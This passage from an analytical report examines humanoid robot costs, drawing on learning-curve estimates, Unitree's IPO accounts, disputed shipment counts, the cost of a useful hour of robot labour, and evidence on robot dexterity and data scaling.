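| Motors, drivers, bearings | $12,000 | 20 million | 1.0 | 20% | $9,600 |
| Computers and cameras | $15,000 | 1 billion | 0.03 | 20% | $14,900 |
| Frame, wiring, cooling, battery casing | $19,600 | 20,000 | 10.0 | 10% | $6,800 |
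| Battery | $400 | 4 billion | 0.01 | 20% | $400 |
| Total | $100,000 | | | | $46,800 |

The figure for reducers assumes that manufacturers have sold 5 million industrial robots with six reducers each, and that a humanoid needs 20. Screws and motors get the typical learning rate for mass-made parts. Force sensors and reducers get a lower one, because sensors need individual calibration and making reducers requires precise, specialised machinery. The frame and wiring get a rate of 10% because makers have to redesign them whenever other parts change.

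Battery makers already produce about 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. A million humanoids with 2 kWh each would need 0.1% of that, and 20 million would need 2%, so they would add almost nothing to the industry's experience. McKinsey's cost share for the battery would come to at least $5,000 here, but 2 kWh costs only $400 at the price of bus batteries. The difference presumably pays for casings and electronics made in small batches, so the table counts it as part of the frame's cost.

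The parts-based estimate is more than four times the single-curve estimate. Most of the difference comes from the parts' past production rather than their lower learning rates. Even with a 20% learning rate for every part, the robot would cost about $38,900, because so many motors, computers and cameras have already been made that robots add few doublings of cumulative production.

But other industries will keep improving those shared parts. If motors, computers, cameras and batteries became 5% cheaper each year for ten years because of cars and phones, the total would fall to about $36,800. That equals a single learning rate of 9.5%, coincidentally close to the 9.2% that Barwick, Kwon and colleagues measured for car batteries. Most of this extra saving would come with time, even if no one built more robots.

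In the example, roller screws shrink from 25% of the bill of materials to 7%, while computers and cameras grow from 15% to 32%. The overall learning rate stays between 5% and 9% per doubling. It does not drop as it does for electrolyser stacks, because robots eventually become the main buyers of reducers and a large market for motors, so the cumulative production of those parts starts to double too.

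The result depends heavily on what counts as past production. If roller screws benefit from experience with ordinary ball screws, and ball-screw factories have already made enough for 4 million robots, the screws gain only 2.6 doublings instead of 9. Their final cost would then be about $14,000 instead of $3,400, and the total would be $57,400. The figure for computers and cameras is also weak because the example leaves out bulk discounts. A firm that orders a million computers will pay much less for each than one that orders a hundred.

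Trade barriers could also split production experience between supply chains. McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* puts China's share of capacity at 90% for permanent magnets, 40% for precision bearings and for position sensors, and 30% for driver boards. American makers who had to buy elsewhere would start from a smaller base of experience for every part. Roland Berger estimates that such restrictions would add two to three times the normal price to the cost of critical components. Suppliers everywhere would also have to expand fast enough to make 400 million reducers, which may be harder than lowering their cost.

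The example assumes that the design stays the same, but makers can save more by leaving out an expensive part than by waiting for it to get cheaper. McKinsey notes that cycloidal reducers, which have wider industrial uses, are easier to make in large numbers than the strain-wave reducers common in humanoids. A smaller robot with fewer joints needs fewer reducers of either type. Unitree's G1, which is much smaller and less capable than the robot in the example, already sells for far less than that robot's final cost.

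## Humanoid prices, unit costs and shipments so far

Unitree's accounts show whether its low prices come from low costs or thin margins. The company listed its shares in Shanghai in August 2026. Unitree's *Prospectus for Initial Public Offering and Listing on the STAR Market* (2026) reports the sales, revenue and costs of its humanoids over three years, and is the best public record of what humanoids cost to make.

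### Three years of accounts

Unitree launched its first humanoid, the full-size H1, in August 2023 and sold five that year. In 2025 it sold more than 5,000 humanoids of several models.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids built | 9 | 545 | 5,716 |
| Humanoids sold | 5 | 412 | 5,215 |
| Cumulative sales | 5 | 417 | 5,632 |
| Average price (yuan) | 593,400 | 260,400 | 166,400 |
| Gross margin | 87.67% | 69.26% | 63.18% |
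| Unit cost (yuan) | 73,200 | 80,100 | 61,300 |

The last row follows from the two above it:

unit cost = average price × (1 − gross margin)

For 2025 this gives a cost per robot of 166,400 × 0.3682, or about 61,300 yuan (roughly $9,000). Unitree also reports that the humanoids it sold that year cost 319.6 million yuan to make, and dividing this by the 5,215 sold gives the same result. The figure covers parts, labour and factory overheads but not research or marketing.

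Unitree's average price fell 72% in two years, while its unit cost fell only 16%. The price fell by 427,000 yuan, but the cost per robot fell by only 12,000 yuan, so gross profit per robot fell by about 415,000 yuan. Gross profit was still almost two thirds of the price in 2025, so Unitree's prices are low mainly because its robots are cheap to make.

A unit cost of $9,000 is already below the $10,700 that Todd's calculation reaches after a thousandfold rise in output. This does not mean the industry has achieved the calculated cost reduction early, because Todd started from a $100,000 machine and Unitree mostly sells a smaller and less capable one.

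### Two curves from the same robots

Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, Unitree's cumulative sales doubled about 10.1 times. Fitting Wright's law to the first and last years gives two very different exponents:

b (price) = ln(593,400 / 166,400) / ln(5,632 / 5) ≈ 0.18

b (cost) = ln(73,200 / 61,300) / ln(5,632 / 5) ≈ 0.025

The first means that price fell about 12% per doubling, and the second means that unit cost fell less than 2%. An estimate based only on list prices would have put the learning rate about seven times too high.

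The five robots from 2023 are a poor starting point, however. They were an early version of the H1, sold when very few commercial humanoids were available, and Unitree warns that their price and margin are not comparable with those of later years. Without them, cumulative sales go from 417 to 5,632, which is 3.8 doublings. Over that range, price fell 11% per doubling and unit cost fell about 7%.

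The 7% is the more sensible estimate of Unitree's learning so far, but it rests on only two points, so it has the wide error bands of any short record. The estimate also has a large effect on forecasts. After another ten doublings, Unitree's cumulative sales would be about 5.8 million, and its unit cost would be about 51,000 yuan at the rate from 2023, 30,000 yuan at the rate from 2024, and 17,000 yuan if a forecaster mistook the price curve for the cost curve.

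The estimated learning rate also depends on what counts as past production. Counting robots built instead of robots sold raises it only from 7% to 7.4%. But Unitree attributes part of its low humanoid costs to components that its four-legged robots also use, and it sold over 10,000 four-legged robots from 2023 to 2024 alone. If both kinds of robot count equally as experience, cumulative sales doubled only 1.9 times between 2024 and 2025, and the same fall in cost implies a learning rate of 13%. Neither count is clearly right, since the two kinds of robot share only some parts.

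*Unitree's IPO Roadshow* (Zheng, 2026) reports that, at an online briefing for investors, Unitree's finance director, Wang Feng, credited cheaper production and purchasing. Purchasing seems to have more room to lower costs, since materials made up 82% of costs across all of Unitree's products in 2025 and direct labour only 8%. If its workers became twice as fast, the average product would cost about 4% less to make.

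Larger factories have so far played almost no part in lowering costs. At the end of 2025 Unitree owned fixed assets worth only 35 million yuan, about $5 million. It rented all its buildings, hired much of its assembly labour through contractors and outsourced some steps, such as moulding and machining. It plans to spend 624 million yuan from its share sale on a factory. Economies of scale accounted for a fifth to a third of the fall in the cost of solar panels and batteries, so Unitree may still have most of that saving to come. But expensive machinery may not pay off until the design stops changing.

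### From the H1 to the G1 and R1

The average also mixes different robots. In May 2024 Unitree released the G1, a medium-sized humanoid that quickly became its main product. Unitree says the G1 has a lower price, unit cost and margin than the H1. A switch to the smaller model therefore lowers all three averages, as with collaborative robots.

This effect could explain the whole fall in cost between 2024 and 2025. Suppose that in both years an H1 cost 120,000 yuan to make and a G1 cost 55,000. If H1s were 38% of sales in 2024 and 10% in 2025, the average cost would fall from about 80,000 to 61,500 yuan with no learning. Unitree's published cost breakdown puts all humanoids in one category, so it can't be used to rule this out.

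Unitree's average unit cost rose between 2023 and 2024, from 73,200 yuan for the first five H1s to 80,100 yuan, which suggests that the product mix matters. A G1 costs less than an H1, so the H1s sold in 2024 must have cost more than that year's average. Either the H1 became more expensive to make or the later ones carried more equipment. In both cases, the two averages are not for the same product.

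The average cost could also understate learning if the mix of models sold changed. By mid-2026 the basic G1 started at 85,000 yuan, about half the average price of a Unitree humanoid in 2025, so many buyers must have chosen better-equipped versions or bigger robots. If the share of those grew, the cost of a given model fell faster than the average cost.

In 2025 Unitree launched the R1, a smaller humanoid that starts at 29,900 yuan. If Unitree sells many of them, its average price will fall sharply. Anyone who fits a curve to Unitree's average prices in 2027 will need to know how many R1s those averages include.

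### The four-legged robots

Unitree began selling four-legged robots in 2017 and has sold far more of them than humanoids, so their costs should be a more reliable guide.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robots sold | 3,121 | 7,136 | 23,037 |
| Average price (yuan) | 38,300 | 32,300 | 30,300 |
| Gross margin | 43.71% | 51.65% | 56.72% |
| Unit cost (yuan) | 21,500 | 15,600 | 13,100 |

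Unitree's margin on four-legged robots rose, so the fall in price understates the fall in cost. Counting only sales from 2023 onwards, price fell 7% per doubling and unit cost about 14%. For humanoids, price fell faster than cost. Judging by cost, Unitree appears to learn faster on four-legged robots than on humanoids, but a forecaster who relied on prices would have concluded the opposite.

The 14% learning rate is probably too low, because it leaves out everything Unitree sold before 2023. Including those robots would make the starting total larger, so the same fall in unit cost would be spread over fewer doublings. The rate would be 20% if Unitree had sold 5,000 four-legged robots before 2023, and 25% if it had sold 10,000. Counting only from 2023, unit cost fell 17% per doubling in 2024 and 10% in 2025.

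The mix of models again makes the figures harder to interpret, and it is unclear whether changes in the mix raised or lowered the average cost. Unitree attributes the higher margin partly to growing sales of its industrial models, which would tend to raise the average cost, but it also lists changes in the mix among the reasons the average price fell. Four-legged robots still show that Unitree can cut the cost of a legged machine substantially. They have fewer joints than humanoids and no hands, so humanoid costs may not fall at the same rate.

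### The 40% figure

Goldman Sachs estimated in early 2024 that the cost of making a humanoid had fallen 40% in a year, from a range of $50,000 to $250,000 to a range of $30,000 to $150,000. Its analysts had expected a fall of 15% to 20%. Many articles about humanoids repeat the 40% figure.

According to Unitree's accounts, its unit cost for humanoids rose 9% in 2024 and fell 23% in 2025. If the cost had fallen 40% a year from 2023, each humanoid would have cost about 26,000 yuan to make in 2025, but the actual figure was 61,300. Unitree's average price did fall at roughly that rate, by 56% in 2024 and 36% in 2025.

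Unitree's savings alone cannot refute an estimate for the whole industry, since makers of larger robots may well have saved more, for instance by switching to cheaper Chinese parts. But the Goldman Sachs figure compares two ranges, each with a top five times its bottom, and it dates from a time when makers were building mostly prototypes. It is therefore weak evidence of how much costs fall when production doubles, and using it as a learning rate would be far too optimistic.

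### Rising sales and falling margins in 2026

Unitree's revenue rose 69.93% from a year earlier to 665 million yuan in the third quarter of 2026, its first as a listed company, according to Hu (2026) in *Unitree's Third-Quarter Net Profit Falls 49.55%*. Net profit was 113 million yuan, down 17.37% from a year earlier and 49.55% from the second quarter. Research spending more than tripled, to 127 million yuan, as Unitree hired researchers and bought computing power to train AI models for its robots.

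Research is not part of unit cost, but the gross margin also fell. Z Finance's *Unitree's First Quarterly Report Since Listing* (2026) calculates that it went from 58.42% to 50.58% across all products over the first three quarters. If the products and their unit costs had stayed the same, a price drop of about 16% would have produced that change.

Costs may have gone up too. Unitree had warned investors earlier in the year that memory chips had become much more expensive worldwide. Cheaper models with lower margins could also have made up more of the sales. The quarterly figures do not separate these causes, but each makes price a worse guide to learning. Hu notes that some humanoid models have become cheaper as suppliers multiply and competition grows. Unitree had also told investors that falling demand from robot rental businesses could lead to price competition.

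Unitree's strongest competitor is AgiBot, a Shanghai firm founded in 2023. Z Finance reports that AgiBot's co-founder Peng Zhihui put its revenue for the first half of 2026 at nearly 2 billion yuan, against Unitree's 1.15 billion. The two companies sell different mixes of products, but Unitree no longer has the scale advantage it had in 2025.

Humanoid prices vary widely between makers. UBTech, based in Shenzhen, sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 for about 820 million yuan, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1* (Liao, 2026). That is about 760,000 yuan each, including related services, or 4.6 times Unitree's average. UBTech still made a loss that year, with a gross margin of 38% across all its products. Leju, which sold 910 humanoids of all sizes from 2023 to 2025, also lost money. If UBTech sold fewer robots and Unitree sold more, the industry's average price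 would fall by a quarter or more, even if neither company cut its prices.

### How many humanoids makers have shipped

The production data for the learning curve are less reliable than the cost data. At least five organisations have counted humanoid shipments for the first half of 2026, and the highest count is more than twice the lowest.

| Organisation | Shipments, January to June 2026 | What it counted |
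|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | about 19,100 | All makers |
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | All makers |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | All makers |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | over 30,000 | Chinese makers |
| National humanoid industry group | over 40,000 | Chinese makers |

The first three are market research firms. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives the lowest figure. ChinaTechNews (2026) attributes that figure to Smart Analytics Global and lists it alongside those of Counterpoint and the alliance. The highest comes from Zhang Feng, who heads the national group and announced it at a robot conference in Beijing. Zhang said China made 97% of the world's humanoids, so the world total would be about 41,000.

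Part of the disagreement is over which robots count as humanoids. Unitree leaves out two-armed robots on wheels (China Daily, *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector*). Counterpoint appears to include them, since it ranks Galbot, which sells such robots to factories, as the third-largest maker (Yang, 2026, *Counterpoint: Global Humanoid Shipments Up Nearly 300%*). It may also be unclear whether small robots for children and hobbyists count. IDC found that Chinese makers have started selling small, cheap humanoids to households online (IT Home, 2026, *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Near 25,000 in First Half*).

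Totals also depend on whether they count robots built, shipped or sold. In 2024 Unitree built 545 humanoids and shipped 537, but recorded 412 as sold because some customers had not yet accepted delivery. The number built was 32% higher than the number sold in 2024 and 10% higher in 2025.

Some reports also confuse where robots were made with where they were shipped. IDC's figure of 19,000 for China, or 77.9% of the world total, measures shipments in the Chinese market, but TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) presents it as the number that China shipped. Chinese firms' share of production is much higher because they also export.

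None of this clearly explains the gap between 22,000 and 40,000. Counterpoint counts about 19,500 robots shipped by the five largest makers, leaving roughly 2,500 for everyone else. If those five figures are right, the other makers must have shipped more than 20,000 to reach the national group's total. China has some 150 humanoid companies, so that would be about 140 each, although Leju, fifth in Counterpoint's ranking, shipped only 650. The group seems more likely to have used a much wider definition, but Liao notes that it did not disclose its method.

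The research firms do agree on the pace of growth. Their figures and growth rates imply that makers shipped between 4,700 and 5,500 humanoids in the first half of 2025. Shipments then grew by a factor of 3.7 to 5.3 in a year, doubling roughly every five to six months, in line with Denain and Rivière's estimate for 2022 to 2025.

### What the counts do to a fitted slope

Overcounting robots by the same factor every year doesn't change the exponent, because the exponent depends on the ratio of later to earlier cumulative production. Errors arise when the definition changes between years, or when a forecaster takes 2025 from one source and 2026 from another. This mistake is easy to make with the Chinese figures. A report in March put China's shipments for all of 2025 at about 14,400, and five months later Zhang announced 40,000 for half a year. Liao warns that the two figures are not directly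 comparable.

IDC's data allow a rough test. It values shipments in the first half of 2026 at over $740 million, or about $30,000 per robot. The number of robots grew 432% in a year and their total value 323%, so the average price fell about 21%. If makers had built 9,000 humanoids by mid-2025 and 20,000 by the end of that year, the price fell 10% with each doubling of cumulative production using the lowest count for the first half of 2026, and 8% using the highest. At those rates, ten more doublings would bring $100,000 down to about $34,000 and $43,500, respectively.

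That gap is modest because cumulative production more than quadrupled over the year on every count. The gap is wider over shorter periods. From the end of 2025 to mid-2026, cumulative production doubled 0.97 times on the lowest count and 1.6 times on the highest. If costs fell 20% in those six months, the learning rate would be 21% or 13%, respectively. At those rates, a $100,000 robot would cost $10,000 or $25,000 after ten doublings.

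Price estimates also depend on shipment counts. Unitree's revenue from all products in the first half of 2026 was 1.15 billion yuan, and Counterpoint puts its humanoid shipments at over 7,000. Even if all the revenue came from humanoids, their average price was at most 165,000 yuan, slightly below the 2025 figure. If humanoids brought in 52% of revenue, as they did in 2025, the average was about 85,000 yuan, or about 101,000 yuan using Smart Analytics Global's count of 5,900.

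Either way, the price would have fallen by 40% to 50% while Unitree's cumulative sales roughly doubled. A learning curve fitted to those six months would give a learning rate of around 40%, but much of that could come from buyers choosing an R1 at 29,900 yuan instead of a G1 at 85,000.

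## What humanoids can do at work, and what an hour of their work costs

Unitree's R1 costs about a third as much as its G1, but a factory would save money by choosing it only if it could do more than about a third of the G1's work. Humanoid work has no standard unit like a watt of solar capacity. To judge when employers will buy humanoids in large numbers, a forecaster therefore needs the cost of a useful hour, meaning the cost of having humanoids do what a human worker does in an hour.

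### Purchase price, running costs and output

The cost of a useful hour is

H = (P/(L·h) + M·P/h + E + K + S) / r

P is the purchase price, L is the robot's lifetime in years and h is the number of hours it works each year, so the first term spreads the price over the robot's working life. M is yearly maintenance as a share of the price. E, K and S are the hourly costs of electricity, computing and human supervision. r is the robot's output relative to a worker's, so a robot that works half as fast has an r of 0.5.

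Todd's hourly estimate fits this formula. A $10,000 robot that works around the clock for three years works 26,280 hours, so its price comes to $0.38 an hour. Maintenance at a third of the price each year adds another $0.38, and electricity adds $0.03. The total is $0.79 an hour, or $0.18 for a $2,000 robot. Computing might at first add as much as $10 an hour, based on the price of OpenAI's o1 model, but Todd expects algorithms to become about three times as efficient each year, which would reduce the $10 to about one cent after six years.

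The estimate sets S to zero and r to 1 because Todd is describing robots that can fully replace people in physical jobs. Todd expects lower demand if the robots perform badly, which seems likely at first. The estimate also leaves out the cost of installing each robot and training it for its job. If that cost were $10,000 per robot, it would add as much to the hourly cost as the purchase price does.

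### Success rates, speed and new settings

Epoch AI's *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) is the widest survey of what robots can do without a human controller. It assessed 14 tasks, considering the best robot of any shape for each. All three navigation tasks, such as delivering food, had reached at least pilot use. Of the eleven tasks that involve handling objects, only picking warehouse goods of varying weight and fragility had reached full commercial use. The robots that do it are not humanoids. Amazon's Vulcan is a fixed arm, and Boston Dynamics' Stretch is a box-unloading machine that an employee has to move into place.

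| Task | Robot | Success rate | Speed relative to a person | Shown in new settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking mixed warehouse goods | Amazon's Vulcan | Over 99% | Nearly equal | Not needed in a fixed site |
| Plugging connectors into battery packs | CATL's humanoids | 99% | Equal | Not reported |
| Folding napkins | DYNA's robot | 99.4% over 24 hours | 60% | Yes |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Physical Intelligence's arms | 95% | About 20% | Yes, in a new home |
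| Sorting parcels on a conveyor belt | Figure's humanoid | 95% over one hour | About 25% | No |
| Opening a lock with a key | Physical Intelligence's robot | About 52%, averaged over a set of hard tasks | About 20% | No |

The warehouse figure comes from interviews with roboticists, and the others are mostly the companies' own claims. The CATL result is impressive if true, because the connectors hang from flexible cables that twist and sag.

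Rivière and Denain found that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Because a robot can work 20 hours a day, they are more concerned about transfer than speed. Transfer is the ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks without extensive retraining. Most demonstrations show a robot that its makers have tuned for one task in one setting.

Homes are the hardest test of transfer. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cites Stanford's yearly AI Index, which found that robots succeeded 89.4% of the time in simple simulations but only 12.4% of the time on realistic household tasks.

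### Factory trials and paying customers

Chinese trial lines provide the most detailed figures, though nearly all come from the robots' makers. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes robots from Aitu, a sewing-technology company, that separate pieces of fabric and lay them out for sewing. Aitu reports a 97% success rate at separating the pieces, for one product type and one fabric, and estimates that a robot could pay for itself in about 18 months.

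That estimate is hard to reconcile with the robot's speed. *Humanoid Robots Enter the Factory at Only 30% of Human Efficiency?* (Tide News, 2026) reports that Aitu's chief executive put its efficiency at 20% to 30% of a worker's. The reporter watched the prototype take ten seconds to move a piece of cloth onto a table. Even if the robot worked three shifts a day without supervision, it would replace 0.6 to 0.9 of a worker. At the 80,000 yuan a year that Guotai Securities assumed for a worker, it would save 72,000 to 108,000 yuan in 18 months. Chinese industrial humanoids have typically cost several times as much, so Aitu must be counting on a much cheaper robot, a faster one or more expensive workers.

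A second robot in the Xinhua report, the G2 from PIABOT Robotics, was faster than a person at tapping holes in seat-belt parts. The worker took about 18 seconds for each, and the G2 took as little as 12.9 seconds. In another trial, the G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, or one every 12.6 seconds. Its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.13%.

High reliability matters because a person has to fix each failure. A robot that did 2,283 tasks in a shift with a 97% success rate would fail about 68 times. If each failure took a person one minute to fix, the fixes would take up 14% of that person's shift. With a 99% success rate they would take up 5%, and with 99.9% about 0.5%.

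Results elsewhere are more limited. New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* (2026), from a firm that sells market reports, says that Agility Robotics' Digit has moved more than 100,000 crates for the logistics company GXO under a paid contract. At one crate a minute, that would be about 1,700 hours of work, less than a year for one person. Figure has livestreamed its humanoids sorting parcels day and night. The only Tesla results in Epoch AI's review are for the Optimus robot putting a rubbish bag into a bin in Tesla's own training warehouse.

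Carmakers were among the first to try humanoids. UBTech's Walker S robots have moved, sorted, assembled and inspected parts on trial lines, Liao reports. But people are still faster than the humanoids in car factories, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). Tide News found that the humanoids at a Zeekr car factory had gone back to the laboratory for adjustment. Other manufacturers refused its requests to visit, most often giving the same reason. In electronics manufacturing, humanoids are slower than workers and cost more than ordinary robot arms, according to Yicai's *Slower Than Workers, Costlier Than Robot Arms* (2026).

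According to Tide News, the carmaker BYD plans to put more than 20,000 of its own humanoids to work in its factories in 2026, and the sewing-machine maker Jack Technology has settled an order for 2,000. These are plans, and BYD could accept poor results from its own robots for longer than an outside customer would.

Most current buyers do not need a robot that can match a worker. Universities want one they can program, and event organisers want one that can dance. Caixin's October 2026 report on Unitree's results said that robots went mainly to commercial shows and research, and had not yet reached production lines on a large scale. eWeek's *Unitree CEO Says Humanoid Robots Near 'ChatGPT Moment'* adds that universities and research institutes are still much of Unitree's customer base. UBTech's orders come from car factories and warehouses, but also from centres that use robots to record training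 data. Sales to universities and event organisers add to cumulative production, but they are not evidence that an hour of useful work has become cheap enough for a factory.

Caixin's *Unitree Shares Decline as Founder Flags Limits of Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said the robots were not ready for large-scale factory use. He said they were less efficient than people at simple assembly and needed retraining for each new task. Unitree's shares fell 16% after his remarks.

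### What a price cut is worth

Suppose a robot works at half a worker's speed and takes up a tenth of the time of a supervisor who costs $30 an hour. Supervision then costs $3 per hour the robot runs. The table keeps Todd's other assumptions, with computing costs at zero. The last column assumes the robot works only one eight-hour shift, six days a week, and still lasts three years.

| Purchase price | Todd's assumptions | Half speed, with supervision | Half speed, with supervision, one shift |
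|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $7.64 | $21.28 | $59.48 |
| $10,000 | $0.79 | $7.58 | $11.40 |
| $2,000 | $0.18 | $6.36 | $7.13 |
| Free | $0.03 | $6.06 | $6.06 |

Cutting the robot's price from $100,000 to $10,000 greatly lowers the cost of a useful hour in every column. Cutting it again to $2,000 lowers that cost by 77% under Todd's assumptions, but by only 16% for the supervised robot that works around the clock. At a 20% learning rate, the second cut takes more than seven doublings of cumulative production. Doubling the robot's speed would halve the cost of a useful hour without any of those doublings.

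Even so, $7.58 is far below $30, so an American warehouse could gain a great deal from a slow $10,000 robot with a part-time supervisor. Chinese factories would gain less. At 80,000 yuan a year, a worker on the same single shift costs about $4.70 an hour. If a supervisor earns the same, the half-speed robot costs $2.50 per useful hour when it runs around the clock, but $6.30 when it works one shift, which is more than the worker's wage. Cutting the robot's price to $2,000 would lower the one-shift cost to about $2.10.

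Supervision also sets a limit that cutting the robot's price cannot remove. If a supervisor earns as much as a worker, the robot can save money only if it needs a share of the supervisor's time smaller than r. For example, a robot that works at a quarter of a worker's speed can save money only if one person can supervise more than four of them. Running the robot for more hours does not help, because it needs supervision during those hours too. Rivière and Denain's point that long hours make up for slow work therefore applies when the main expense is the machine rather than supervision.

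Benjie Holson, a roboticist at the warehouse-robot company Robust AI, published a similar calculation in the newsletter General Robots, with a less favorable result. Holson assumed a $60,000 robot that lasts three years, with annual costs of $4,000 for repairs and downtime and $2,000 for supervision by a remote operator shared among 50 robots. The total is $26,000 a year, or about $10.40 for each hour of a single shift. But Holson's robot works at a third of a person's speed and loses another 15% of its value because it cannot switch to other jobs in quiet periods. Its r is therefore 0.28, and a useful hour costs about $37, compared with $30 for a worker.

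Hardware makes up more than three quarters of the yearly cost in this example, and the robot would break even at a price of about $46,000. Doubling the robot's speed would lower the cost of a useful hour to $18, compared with about $23 from halving its price. Holson considered speed the most important figure for a humanoid company to track, and thought a cost of $30,000 nearly impossible to reach. Unitree's small humanoids have since sold for much less, but nobody has shown that they can do the work Holson had in mind.

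### Brooks's objections

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner and later sold thousands of two-armed factory robots, thinks that r will stay low for a long time. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that robot makers are collecting the wrong data. Many of them train robots on video of people's hands, but people also rely on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. In an experiment he describes, a woman took seven seconds to pick up and light a match, and four times as long when her fingertips were numbed.

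Brooks also disputes the comparison with speech recognition, image labelling and chatbots. Those systems learned from huge collections of data, but only after engineers had found good ways to record and encode sound, pictures and text, and nobody has an equivalent for touch. Most robot learning maps sensor readings directly to the next movement, whereas Brooks suspects that people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

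In the January 2026 scorecard that appears with *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks repeats the forecast that deployable dexterity will remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", though it may improve markedly. Brooks also says that makers are building lighter robots because heavy walking robots are dangerous if they fall, but the lighter ones cannot carry much.

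Brooks also doubts the price forecasts. Chips became cheap because engineers could keep shrinking them, but a machine that lifts real loads cannot shrink in the same way. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as saying that robots might become at most about four times smaller and cheaper, which would bring a $100,000 robot down to $25,000. At that price instead of $10,000, the cost of a useful hour rises from $0.79 to $1.93 under Todd's assumptions, and from $7.58 to $9.87 for the half-speed robot with a supervisor. Brooks's doubts about dexterity would affect the result much more than this limit on price.

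Brooks and Holson both work at Robust AI, which sells wheeled robots that compete with humanoids for warehouse customers. Holson has nevertheless changed position on part of the argument. In September 2025 Holson published 15 household challenges, such as spreading peanut butter and using a key, and expected the hardest to take a year or more. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, using only cameras. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* quotes Holson explaining that a camera close to the fingers can see the rubber tips and the object deform, which lets the robot infer how hard it is pressing. Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six.

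The robot succeeded only about half the time on those tasks, and Holson warns that it might fail with a different table, light or sock. So cameras can replace touch in more tasks than Brooks's argument suggests, but these results do not show that they can do so reliably.

### More data and better control

Companies report much higher success rates for their newer systems. Generalist AI's *GEN-1*, from April 2026, reports an average success rate of 99% on tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones, against 64% for the company's previous model. The new model folds a box in about 12 seconds instead of 34. Generalist AI trained it on half a million hours of recordings from people wearing sensors, and then needed about one hour of robot data for each task. The company acknowledges that other tasks it tried did not reach 99%. Another start-up, Sunday, reports 99.1% success over 778 folds of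 nine types of garment (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 466*).

*GE-Act 2.0* (2026) also measures how success on unfamiliar tasks changes with hours of training recordings. The success rate rose from 17.1% with 300 hours to 22.6% with 1,200, 27.3% with 5,000 and 44.1% with 30,000. Nearly every type of skill improved, but the robots failed all 240 attempts to close a zip.

Other studies also found that success rose with more data. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that success across 25 tasks and three kinds of robot rose as data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. In *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026), success in unfamiliar settings rose by a roughly constant amount each time robot data doubled between 200 and 3,000 hours.

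Two studies bear on Brooks's claim about video. *EgoScale* (2026) trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of first-person video of people, and robots with hands got steadily better at real tasks as the hours increased. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) kept the robot data fixed and added up to 7,831 hours of such video, and the success rate rose with each addition. But it ran only 20 trials per task, and even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of 14%, so its results can't establish that a robot is reliable enough for a factory.

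If the success rate kept rising at the fastest pace in *GE-Act 2.0*, 6.5 percentage points per doubling of data, reaching 99% would take about 10 million hours of recorded data. This is a crude estimate, because the last few points are usually the hardest and better methods could reduce the amount needed. At $30 an hour, the recording would cost about $300 million, a third of what Unitree raised when it listed its shares. A company pays this once and can use the result in every robot it sells, including those already at work.

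The relationship may not hold that far. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, notes that controlled studies are still rare, that variety in the data matters more than volume, and that nobody has shown a dependable link between a model's training error and its success at real tasks. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) argues that a robot can generalise well and still lack precision. Wang describes the same weakness in Unitree's robots, which often fail in the last moment of a grasp because they cannot correct small errors or process touch (Asia Business Daily, *Unitree Chairman*). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Wang expects robotics' "ChatGPT moment" in two to three years at the earliest and five or even ten at the latest. By that Wang means a robot that can do about 80% of tasks in an unfamiliar place on spoken or written instructions. A year earlier Wang had said five years at most.

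AI may also reduce the human work that robots need. Clark's *Import AI 463* describes an Nvidia system in which coding agents improved robots' control software without human help and reached 99% success on a few tasks, such as cutting a zip tie. Anthropic found in tests that newer AI models are better at recognising when a robot's next move will fail. Using such a model as a supervisor still makes the robot slightly worse overall, although the best models help with tasks the robot cannot do alone.

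Robots could be worth buying for many narrow factory jobs even if Brooks is right that they will still lack human-level dexterity in 2036. If better control brought the $10,000 robot from half a worker's speed to full speed and cut supervision from a tenth of a person's time to a hundredth, an hour of useful work would cost $1.09 instead of $7.58.

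## How many humanoids could be built

If better software made humanoids worth buying for many factory jobs, manufacturers would still need time to build them. Denain and Rivière estimate how long this would take in an April 2026 study for Epoch AI. They assume that ordinary engineers and workers run the expansion, and leave aside the possibility that robots help build more robots.

### The trend so far

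The study starts from output in 2025 and its growth since 2022:

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If the humanoid trend continued to 2031, makers would build about 75 million that year, but Denain and Rivière doubt that it will continue. Output doubles easily when it starts from a few hundred robots, and purchases for research and marketing are weak evidence of future demand from employers. The trend for four-legged robots is more reliable because firms already use them for inspection and security. Denain and Rivière still give the humanoid figures some weight because makers have hardly begun to invest in automated production lines, which could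 keep output growing fast.

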